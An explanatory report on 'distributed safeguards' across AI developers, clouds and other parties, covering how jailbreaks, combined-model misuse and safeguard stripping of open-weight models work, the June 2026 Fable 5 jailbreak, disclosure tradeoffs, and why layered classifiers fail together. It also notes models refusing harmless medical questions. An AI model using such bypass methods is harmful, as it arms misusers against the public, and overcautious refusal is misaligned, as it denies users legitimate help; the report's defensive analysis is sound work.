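# Distributed safeguards against published attack methods on AI systems

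## AI safeguards, the companies that hold them, and the origin of the phrase

A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using an AI system for harm. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, put several safeguards around each model, and each company normally maintains its own. Some methods of misuse don't fit this arrangement because they work against many companies' models or use several models at once. Once someone publishes such a method, it can't be withdrawn, and anyone can repeat it. "Distributed safeguards" are the protections that AI developers, cloud companies, online platforms and outside institutions would have to provide collectively against such methods. The phrase is recent and came into use without a definition, so this section first describes the safeguards and the companies a model passes through on its way to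 a user.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, lists four layers of protection for its Fable 5 model: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes much the same protections among its members.

Safety training, or refusal training, happens before release. The developer shows the model examples of requests it should refuse and rewards it for refusing similar ones, so that it later refuses a user who asks for bomb-making instructions. This changes the model's behavior but leaves most of its knowledge in place, which is one reason people keep finding ways to extract that knowledge. The training can also make models refuse harmless requests, and the Forum mentions some that decline ordinary medical questions.

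A classifier is a smaller automated system that runs beside the model, checks requests or answers, and blocks those it flags as harmful. Anthropic trains some of its classifiers from a written set of rules. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemical-weapon agents. The first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Classifiers also produce false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these by setting its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

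Access checks determine who may use a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anyone can sign up for Fable, but only partners Anthropic has approved can use Mythos. The company first released Mythos to them for defensive cybersecurity work.

Companies review usage after the fact by keeping records of requests and answers for a time and looking for patterns that no single request would show. If a thief steals a business's login and sends requests under its name, each request may look unremarkable, and only a change in the account's behaviour over days reveals the theft. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic gives stolen credentials as one of its reasons for keeping records and adds that the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts.

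Only some of these layers stay with a model when it changes hands. Refusal training does, because its effects are in the model's parameters. So do the effects of removing dangerous material from the training data, another measure the Forum describes. Classifiers, access checks and usage review are outside the model, so they exist only where a company runs them.

### From the developer to the user

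For example, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page lists Claude Fable 5.2, the current version in late 2026, as sold in Anthropic's own applications, on its developer platform, and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The page covers the models that the company puts under extra rules.

Anthropic sees the usage in its own applications and controls every safeguard there. It keeps consumers' prompts and the model's answers and runs automated checks on them. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, by default, no employee can read a conversation kept under these rules. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the automated systems flag it, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic can also change these safeguards quickly and on its own authority. In June 2026 it suspended Fable 5 under a US export-control order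 that followed a report of a way around the model's safeguards. It trained a new classifier, restored the model to its own products on 1 July, and promised to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

When a cloud company resells the model, who sees what data depends on the cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out many developers' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS staff run and the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. For the Fable models, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them. Anthropic makes that review a condition of access, but according to AWS's *Data retention* page, none of the content goes to Anthropic. AWS does not keep prompts or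 answers for Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS can also act on what it finds by asking a customer to explain its use of a model, and that it can suspend a customer who breaks the terms or does not answer. Anthropic states that its real-time classifiers apply to all Fable traffic, whichever cloud carries it. Together with the copying arrangement, this suggests that changing a classifier on Bedrock takes both companies, since Anthropic has to write the change and AWS presumably has to install it.

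Microsoft's equivalent service, Foundry, handles Claude differently. According to Microsoft, Anthropic itself runs the model there and processes the data, so Anthropic should be able to change a safeguard without waiting for another company. Anthropic can also see the traffic. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reported that automated checks can send content from Foundry to Anthropic's safety reviewers, and quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, will not allow Claude on Foundry because of how the service handles data. For many other developers' models on Foundry, Microsoft processes the prompts, shares none of them with the model's maker, and screens them for harmful content only if someone has turned the filter on. Large customers can apply to modify the abuse monitoring on models that Microsoft sells directly. On Google's cloud, as on Amazon's, the records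 that Anthropic's rules require stay with the cloud provider.

A contract term determines who can see misuse on Bedrock, and the companies changed it within half a year. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic, according to AWS's launch post and InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November, AWS described that setting as a legacy one and shared nothing with Anthropic.

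Many people use Claude through another company's product and have no account with Anthropic or a cloud provider. For example, Momentic sells software testing in which customers describe a test in plain English and Momentic runs it with Claude models rented through Foundry. Momentic knows who its customers are, but the companies that supply the models may see little more than one large business account. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, welcomed Anthropic's new Enterprise Frontier Safeguards scheme because "customer data and identities never leave our side". Under the scheme, business customers can keep usage records in storage they control. Anthropic's automated checks run on those records, and any warnings go to the customer's staff without review by Anthropic employees.

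A product company of this kind can add its own filters and close a user's account, but it cannot change the model's training or exempt its traffic from Anthropic's classifiers. It also carries some of the responsibility, because AWS holds its customers accountable for what their end users type in.

The chain ends differently for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is such a model, unlike Fable. Whoever downloads a copy sees how people use it, while the developer has limited visibility, as AI Frontiers notes in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. That person also decides whether to run a classifier, and can train the copy further until it no longer refuses anything. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker pointed to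 thousands of copies on Hugging Face, a public model repository, that volunteers had retrained to have no safeguards.

A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can restore the outer layers of safeguards, but does not always do so. AWS keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because anyone it turned away could run the same model elsewhere. Without the outer layers, the remaining safeguards are the steps a developer takes before release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, rates careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model among the most important of these. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 policy paper on open-weight models, reported large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no common standard for deciding when to release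 an advanced model openly.

The safeguards on closed models also vary in strength. FAR.AI tested those of several companies for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that some were hardened and others were quick and cheap to defeat. Someone blocked by one model can try another, so the protection a careful company gives the public depends partly on its less careful competitors.

### Jailbreaks, universal and narrow

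A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unblocks a single behaviour, and universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across many different requests, even on unrelated subjects, and a non-universal one as one that works for one request or a few. "Universal" can therefore mean everything within one subject, such as cyberattacks, or several subjects together, and news reports that use the word often don't specify which. Breadth matters because a harmful project usually takes several steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one.

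Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to jailbreaks. The reason, according to Ben Hayum, who wrote the CNAS analysis, is that a model learns the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples, and however good the examples are, the learned boundary is an approximation with gaps. Defenders can still make the gaps very hard to find and close those they know of. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the method in the June report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Such a repair is possible because the jailbreak defeats a particular safeguard, which some company holds and can change.

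### Where the phrase comes from

Some misuse does not require defeating a safeguard. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, builds a general argument on this. One of its examples is the phishing email, which lures its reader to a fraudulent web page. The email's text is ordinary, with a deadline and a link. The harm is in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input, so the only way to ensure that a model never writes a phishing email would be to have it refuse to write emails.

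Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, for example, have defended against phishing for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour reviewing usage after the fact, because an analyst who looks at an account with hundreds of queries has far more information than an automated system that must judge each query as it arrives. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, but they acknowledge that defences outside the model burden the rest of society and make it hard to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

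Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objected that the claim was too broad. Cullen argued that some measures make most sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that a blanket rule for or against either does not help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call safety training useless and make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. Anthropic's later results with classifiers suggest that protection close to the model can help a great deal when the harm is evident in the request, such as a request for a nerve agent, but they do not change the phishing example.

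A few months after the essay, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) gave experimental evidence for a related worry, that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself. Jones and colleagues conclude that such misuse could continue even if jailbreaking became impossible, because it relies on models that work as their makers designed them. A developer would then have to keep reassessing a model for as long as it is on offer, since every new system from another company creates new combinations. Jones and colleagues add that their method could serve adversaries and that countering it requires "new types of defenses".

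Kaunismaa and colleagues introduced the word "distributed" in January 2026, in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They describe another way that a model that is safe on its own can add to risk when someone uses it with other models. They write in the ethics statement that their method, like that of Jones and colleagues, "requires new distributed safeguards, posing research challenges". They published it anyway because they judged that secrecy would not keep adversaries from finding the same weakness.

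Kaunismaa and colleagues do not define the term in their ethics statement. They do not say who would hold a distributed safeguard, what it would consist of, or how to distinguish a method that needs one from a method that a single company can handle. The comparison with the earlier work does not provide a definition either, because "new types of defenses" could mean almost anything. Both papers do describe how harm can follow even when every company's safeguards work as intended on each model. A definition has to start from that situation and consider which companies between the developer and the user could notice the harm and which could act to stop it.

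## When a published method can no longer be contained

While only a few people know of a jailbreak, the company whose model it affects can often deal with it alone by repairing its safeguards before the method spreads. Distributed safeguards become important when that chance has passed. A method is contained as long as only a few people can use it in practice, even if thousands know that it exists or roughly how it works.

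### From private finding to ready-made tool

At first, only one person or team knows an attack method and can decide what happens to it. They may then report it to the affected companies under an embargo, an agreed period in which nobody publishes the flaw while the companies work on a repair. More people can now use the method, but all of them have a reason to keep it quiet.

The next step is usually a published idea, in which the finder explains in general terms how to get past a model's safeguards. A skilled reader may be able to rebuild the method from that, after some time and failed attempts. A published recipe, such as the exact prompt or the code that generates it, saves the reader this work. With a ready-made tool, users need not understand the jailbreak at all. For example, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking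 hacker called Trim had used jailbroken Claude models to build a commercial tool for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a computer system to find its weak points.

Containment mostly fails when an idea becomes a recipe, because many more people can then use the method. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, since publishing the idea also publishes the recipe when one sentence describes the method completely. These stages don't always happen in order, because an embargoed report can leak or a second finder can publish everything at once. A tool is sometimes easier to stop than a recipe. Trim's product, for example, depends on access to Claude, so Anthropic could disrupt it by finding and closing the accounts behind it. It is much harder to stop thousands of people who have copied a prompt.

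### What puts a method beyond containment

A published attack method is dangerous only if other people can reproduce it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested many published attacks for MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces standard tests for AI systems. They could not always match the success rates in the original papers. Some of the attacks were several years old, and newer models may resist them better. The original papers also defined success differently, and some counted any answer that was not an explicit refusal as a success.

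It also matters whether a method transfers, meaning it works on models other than the one it was discovered on. If it doesn't, one company can fix the flaw and nobody else has to act. Maple and colleagues found that attacks tuned to one model or model family did not always transfer to the wider range of models in their benchmark.

A company can repair a flaw in a model it hosts, and its users then get the repaired version. 0DIN (2026), which pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, counted 130 working jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because the model's suspension in June cut testing short. Even so, the decline suggests that a published method can lose much of its value when the company replaces the model.

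Such repairs do not reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because the developer does not control the machines that hold the copies. The developer can publish a new version that resists the jailbreak, but owners of the old one need not install it, and someone who wants to misuse the model has good reason not to. A cloud company's classifier protects only its own service. A jailbreak that works on one open-weight version will therefore keep working on that version indefinitely. Attackers may not need the jailbreak, since they can retrain their copy to stop refusing.

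The main limit on the harm is then the open-weight model's capability, which has been rising in cybersecurity. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites UK AISI tests from July 2026 in which the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, keeping a jailbreak for a new closed model secret delays access to its level of hacking ability by only some months. After that, people can get a similar ability from an open-weight model whose safeguards they can remove.

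### The MLCommons release criteria and what the benchmark measured

Maple and colleagues used many of the same criteria to decide how much of their own work to publish. They recommend weighing how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers, how far an attacker could scale it up, whether anyone can patch it, and what its misuse could lead to. For each detail, they ask whether it merely documents the weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

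As a result, they describe broad categories of attack and give average results, but withhold the prompts, templates and code and do not say which attacks they used within each category. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions.

The criteria lead to different answers for different subjects. For indiscriminate weapons, where attackers often lack specialist knowledge, the authors expect never to publish anything more detailed than results averaged over all the models. Experts advised them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and they expect to publish those once they can attach margins of error. The criteria have no weights or thresholds, though, so two careful people could apply them to the same jailbreak and disagree.

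The benchmark measured how much known jailbreaks weaken models that anyone can download. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests in eleven categories to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then disguised with a jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for requests about indiscriminate weapons. For the three smaller models, the share rose by about 21 percentage points on average. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they detected the disguise or failed to interpret the disguised request.

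These percentages are rough because an automated judge decided which answers were unsafe. It missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates presumably come from a separate set of hand-labelled answers. They cannot both hold for the benchmark's answers, because the judge would then have found an unsafe share of at least 37.9%, about twice the figure it reported. The comparison between plain and disguised requests is probably more reliable than either number alone.

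The benchmark also provides little evidence about determined attackers. Each test was a single message, with no chance to adapt after a refusal, and the benchmark included no closed models. It measured how often known methods work when someone applies them mechanically, which is closer to what a person with copied instructions would do than what an expert would.

### The case for publishing, and the objections

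People who favour publishing jailbreaks in full usually argue that publication does more good than harm because others will find the same method anyway, secrecy does not stop attackers, and defenders need the details to protect themselves. Kaunismaa and colleagues relied on part of this argument when they published their method despite the risk.

There is fairly good evidence that others can find jailbreaks. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reported that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes two years of testing with most of the leading developers. The testers succeeded against every frontier model, although the work has become much harder. But these are expert teams, and their success in finding some universal jailbreak does not show that others would find the same one. If an attacker would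 have found a different method, publishing and fixing the first one does not stop that attacker, and publication may help others before the fix is in place.

Software developers had a similar argument in April 2026, after AI models began to produce large numbers of reports about security flaws. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates such reports for large open-source projects, was tempted to treat any flaw found with AI as "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop using embargoes for them. Dahlman (2026) replied that the cost of finding a flaw varies enormously. One person may find a flaw with a small model on a home computer, while another may need a leading company's model and tens of thousands of dollars. Stanley (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, passed on a blunter version from colleagues, who said that someone with enough time and money can find any flaw. Similarly,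 the prospect that others will find a jailbreak is a reason to publish it only if they will find it soon and cheaply.

Secrets certainly leak. Stanley reported that the volume of reports was causing more accidental embargo breaches, and that some developers were pasting embargoed material into public chatbots. An attacker with money and skill may not need a leak. But secrecy can still be worthwhile because it stops people who could use a jailbreak but could not find or buy one, and they probably outnumber such attackers.

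The claim that defenders need the details is stronger for ordinary software than for jailbreaks. Stanley noted that a public report lets a whole community help with the repair, although Dahlman doubted that it would speed things up and expected more interruptions for the people doing the work. Outsiders cannot repair a hosted AI model, and the company that can repair it can receive the details privately. Maple and colleagues argue that even developers should learn the general mechanism and not the exact test prompts, partly because a developer could train a model to resist those prompts without making it safer in general. The claim is most convincing for defenders whom nobody thinks to contact, such as a small company that hosts an open-weight model, because a public notice may be the only one they get.

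Even for that company, a public notice doesn't need to include a working prompt. The benchmark shows that researchers can publish an idea without instructions for carrying it out, and a general description may be enough for a host to start testing its own filters. Skilled attackers can use the description too, so this compromise works best when the idea is hard to turn into a working method.

### What a delay is worth

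Suppose someone reports a jailbreak privately, and other people would take 90 days on average to find it. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, the probability that somebody else finds it within T days is 1 − e^(−T/90). That probability is 28% for a company that needs 30 days to repair the flaw, so the secret will probably last until the repair. It rises to 86% for a company that needs 180 days.

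The second figure overstates the case for immediate publication because it counts a discovery on day 179 the same as one on day 2. A better measure is the average time someone else has the method before the repair, which is T − 90(1 − e^(−T/90)) days. This is about 4.5 days for the 30-day repair and 102 days for the 180-day repair. Immediate publication would expose the model for the full 30 or 180 days. For the 180-day repair, secrecy therefore reduces exposure by about 78 days on average, even though someone will probably find the method before the repair is ready. The real benefit may be larger, because a second finder might not share the method, while publication gives it to everyone.

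When no repair is possible, as with downloaded copies of an open-weight model, somebody will eventually find the method, and secrecy delays this by 90 days on average. The delay helps only if someone uses it to put other protections in place.

The constant rate is a strong assumption, because it means that a jailbreak nobody has found after a year is as likely to be found tomorrow as it was on the first day. A method that has stayed hidden for that long is probably hard to find, so its rate should be lower. The rate can also rise, for example when more people search or their tools improve. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted around 2,500 serious software flaws that notable organisations published in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find such flaws by itself. Software flaws are not jailbreaks, and part of the increase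 came from an organised effort to find and repair them. But if people found jailbreaks five times as fast, the average time to discovery would fall from 90 days to 18, and the chance that somebody finds the method before a 30-day repair is finished would rise from 28% to 81%.

### Whom withholding slows

The calculation treats everyone who might find the method alike. Commey separates attackers from defenders in a mathematical model of a developer deciding whether to withhold an entire AI model that could help both. Withholding a jailbreak is different, but in both cases it matters who loses time.

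Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the AI model or find a substitute for it. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easily available. Defenders are numerous and scattered, and many have few resources. If the developer withholds the AI model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each get an adequate substitute after a random time, again at a constant rate, and neither group's progress affects the other's. A group either has the capability or does not. In the main example, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

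Withholding then gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey calculates what release would add for a group after t years by multiplying the capability's usefulness to that group, q, by the probability that the group would still lack it, e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. If q is 1 for every group, then after one year release would add about 0.50 for defenders, 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and nearly 1 for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other source. Withholding therefore slows opportunistic attackers most, defenders next and sophisticated attackers least.

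Whether release is the better policy still depends on the assumptions. Commey compared four options, from controlled access to immediate release with minimal restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each option was best under some of them. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations and controlled access in 18.3%. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed considerably when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how long real attackers or defenders take to find a substitute.

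The same reasoning probably favours secrecy more for a jailbreak than for a powerful model. Defenders can use a powerful model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but a jailbreak is useful to them mainly for testing safeguards. With Commey's rates, releasing a jailbreak helps sophisticated attackers more than defenders after a year if defenders get less than about 78% as much use from it as those attackers do. Most jailbreaks presumably fall below that level, and counting opportunistic attackers would strengthen the case for secrecy.

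Commey also considers giving selected defenders the model before everyone else, which resembles an embargo. Suppose the defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, while sophisticated attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then gives the defenders only an 11% chance of finishing in time, and an unlimited head start barely improves it. An embargo has the same weakness if the companies that receive the report are slow to act on it.

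### The jailbreak withheld in July 2026

The researcher known as Pliny the Liberator has both published and withheld claimed jailbreaks. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Pliny claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and posted examples. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). 0DIN nevertheless names Pliny's post as the immediate cause of the US order that took Fable 5 offline. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic classified the jailbreak behind the order as potentially narrow and not universal. In July, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld it.

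The July method was still contained when Pliny announced it. The public learned that it existed, but only Pliny and anyone Pliny had told could use it. Announcing a method without revealing it still has drawbacks. Other people learn that a search can succeed, so more of them may try, and the method may be rediscovered sooner. Companies don't know what to repair unless the finder reports the details privately. Outsiders also cannot judge how broad the method is, a question Pliny and Anthropic had disagreed on in June even with examples to look at.

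An earlier case suggests how much withholding can achieve. In September 2025 a safety researcher discovered that a prompt for generating training data also worked, with minor changes, as a universal jailbreak. The researcher made it reliable on one model in two or three hours, and within days it worked on three of the four leading models tried. The researcher reported it to the companies that had a way to receive such reports, and later published a general description without the prompt. In later tests the prompt never worked on the newest Claude models but worked almost every time on DeepSeek's open-weight models. Withholding the prompt kept it from people who could not have assembled it themselves. But every technique in it was already in the research literature, Pliny had independently built a jailbreak on a similar idea, and no company could repair the copies of DeepSeek's models that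 people had downloaded.

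## What makes a safeguard distributed

The paper that introduced the phrase does not define it, so this report uses its own definition. A safeguard against an attack method is distributed when its effect depends on several parties acting and no single party can produce that effect alone. A party is any organisation that can decide for itself whether to act, such as a developer, a cloud company or a bank.

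Whether a safeguard is distributed depends on the attack method it has to stop. Anthropic could act alone to block the June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5, by adding a classifier to the model. If the same jailbreak had also worked on four competitors' models of similar ability, that classifier would have been only part of the safeguard, because anyone it blocked could have used a competitor's model instead.

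Whether a safeguard is distributed also depends on how much protection people want. An email service that carried half of all mail could shield half of all recipients from a phishing campaign by itself. Shielding nearly everyone would require the other services to act too.

### Three forms

A replicated safeguard is the same protection installed separately by every provider. If a jailbreak works on many companies' models, each company has to adjust its own classifier, because it can't install one on a competitor's service.

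A joint safeguard works only if several parties pool information. Suppose someone splits a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks and sends each one to a different company's model. Better classifiers would not help much, because nothing is wrong with any single request. The companies could recognise the project only by comparing the requests they had received.

A complementary safeguard is a different protection that another party applies at another point on the path to harm. For example, an AI company can refuse to help design a dangerous virus, and a firm that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has ordered part of one. Neither company sees the other's exchange with the customer. The Frontier Model Forum lists DNA screening and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens among its "supporting ecosystem" measures, in which AI developers give information, tools or other support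 to people who defend society in other ways.

Complementary safeguards meet the definition only if neither part is enough alone. If DNA firms caught every dangerous order, the AI company's refusal would add nothing against this harm. The protection would probably still be distributed, but as a replicated safeguard, because every DNA firm would have to run the check.

### Cases that test the definition

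If a company protects one model with ten layers, the protection isn't distributed, however good it is, because the company can add, repair or remove any layer without asking anyone. Engineers call this layering defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes it as having several redundant protections so that safety survives the failure of some. The Forum also calls such layers "complementary", but it means that they make up for each other's weaknesses, whoever holds them.

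The US order of June 2026 did not create a distributed safeguard either, even though two parties acted. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers, which it could have done without the government. The order may also have achieved little. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak had exposed only minor software flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave GPT-5.5 as an example. An order to every company with a comparable model, however, would be a way to bring about a replicated safeguard.

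When three clouds resell one model, a safeguard can be distributed on some of them and not on others. Anthropic can presumably change a classifier by itself on Microsoft's Foundry but needs AWS's help on Amazon's Bedrock. A repair across all three clouds could therefore require between one and four organisations.

The hardest case is an industry in which every company uses the same supplier's classifier. Many companies can use filters such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that such filters are easy to update but sort text into fixed categories, so they can miss harms that the categories or the training examples don't cover. If the supplier hosts the filter, the supplier can fix a flaw for every customer at once, so the repair is not distributed. The decision to use the filter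 is still distributed, because each company has to connect it and act on its warnings. If companies run their own copies, each must also install the repair.

### When the attacker can choose the provider

Suppose ten companies offer models of similar ability. Nine block 99% of attempts at some kind of misuse, and the tenth blocks 40%. The average is 93.1%, so an attacker who picks a company at random would succeed 6.9% of the time. But an attacker who knows which company is weakest will go there and succeed 60% of the time.

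Further improvement at the nine careful companies doesn't change this. If they all reached 99.9%, the average would rise to 93.9%, but the attacker would still succeed 60% of the time. When attackers can choose their target, only improving the weakest company lowers their chance of success. Raising the tenth company from 40% to 90% would cut that chance to 10%.

Real models differ this much. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), the Claude models almost never gave a harmful answer, even under jailbreaks, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed 11.67% of the tests without a jailbreak.

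The calculation exaggerates the danger if the weakest company's model is also less capable. To someone who needs expert help, a 60% chance of a poor answer may be worth less than a 1% chance of a good one. People who run open-weight models can remove the safeguards, so the minimum protection is already close to zero for any task those models do well. Raising the companies' minimum helps mainly with abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

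A classifier shared by the whole industry can lower the chance that an attack prompt works on at least one company's system. Suppose each of ten companies misses 1% of attempts and an attacker tries one prompt at all ten. If their classifiers fail independently, the prompt has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of getting past at least one of them. If all ten use the same classifier, the chance is 1%.

But a prompt that gets past the shared classifier works at all ten companies. Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal argument that institutions using the same model make the same errors. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan also showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off than noisier,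 independent judgements would. For jailbreaks, the severity of the problem depends largely on how fast the supplier repairs the classifier, since one repair can also protect all ten companies.

### When the attacker must get past every layer

For some kinds of misuse, an attacker has to get past several protections, such as a model's refusal training, its classifier and a DNA firm's check. If three protections each let through 10% of attempts and fail independently, together they let through 0.1%. Dung and Mai give the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed on the same occasions.

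Real layers are presumably somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of attempts hit a blind spot that all three layers share, and the layers fail independently on the rest. The share that gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers were fully independent. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would reduce the share only to 5.0%, while one without the blind spot would reduce it to about 0.5%, even if it let through 10% of the attempts that reached it.

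This is why Dung and Mai think research should often favour a technique that fails differently from the others over a more reliable one that fails alongside them. The same reasoning supports complementary safeguards, since disguising a request well enough to fool a classifier does not disguise the DNA order that comes later. Shared failures can also have non-technical causes. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to pay for safety among the general causes of failure, and commercial pressure could weaken many companies' safeguards at the same time.

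The multiplication also assumes that an attacker has to beat all the layers at once. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, warns that layered protections can fail when attackers get past the filters one at a time. If three layers each let through 10% of attempts, beating them all at once takes 1,000 attempts on average. Beating them separately takes about 30, if the attacker can keep each success. Companies therefore have a reason not to reveal which layer blocked a request.

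Many routes to harm have several stages, with a choice of organisations at each. An attacker may be able to choose among AI companies and later among DNA firms. The chance of getting through each stage then depends on the weakest organisation there, and if the stages fail independently, these chances multiply. If the weakest AI company lets through 60% of attempts and the weakest DNA firm 10%, the attacker succeeds 6% of the time.

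### Evidence that safeguards fail together

No published study appears to have compared several companies' live safeguards attempt by attempt. The largest related comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers ordinary questions. It examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so buying from several leading developers may not provide independent opinions.

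*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) showed how fragile such measurements are. Two models may fail together just because some questions are hard for every model, so Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and counted only the agreement that difficulty could not explain. Most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which is unreliable when the models are alike. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the method treated shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard, and found almost no excess agreement. As they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

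If some harmful requests are hard for every classifier to recognise, the layers will fail together on those requests, and multiplying their individual failure rates will underestimate the chance that they all fail. This is true whatever the cause, but the cause affects which remedy is likely to work. Switching to another supplier's classifier may help if the shared weakness comes from similar training, but probably won't if the request itself is hard to judge. In that case, other evidence is more useful, such as a user's history or a later purchase.

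Some studies of classifiers suggest that training matters. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine safety classifiers for one weakness and found it most pronounced in a group whose training data had a known imbalance. Two classifiers derived from another dataset were consistently less affected. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that classifiers did much worse in some areas than in others. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms, they averaged 0.715 for hate speech on Instagram and 0.273 for people misrepresenting their identity. A low average shows where adding another classifier of the same kind may achieve little, although it does not show that the classifiers missed the same posts.

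*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for cleaning training data with three classifiers for screening a model's use. All four filters passed the same 257,210 sentences, but each classifier classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. The classifiers most often flagged content about intellectual property, privacy and politics, which the filters largely missed. Some of those classifications will be wrong, but using four filters clearly doesn't help catch content that none of them is designed to detect.

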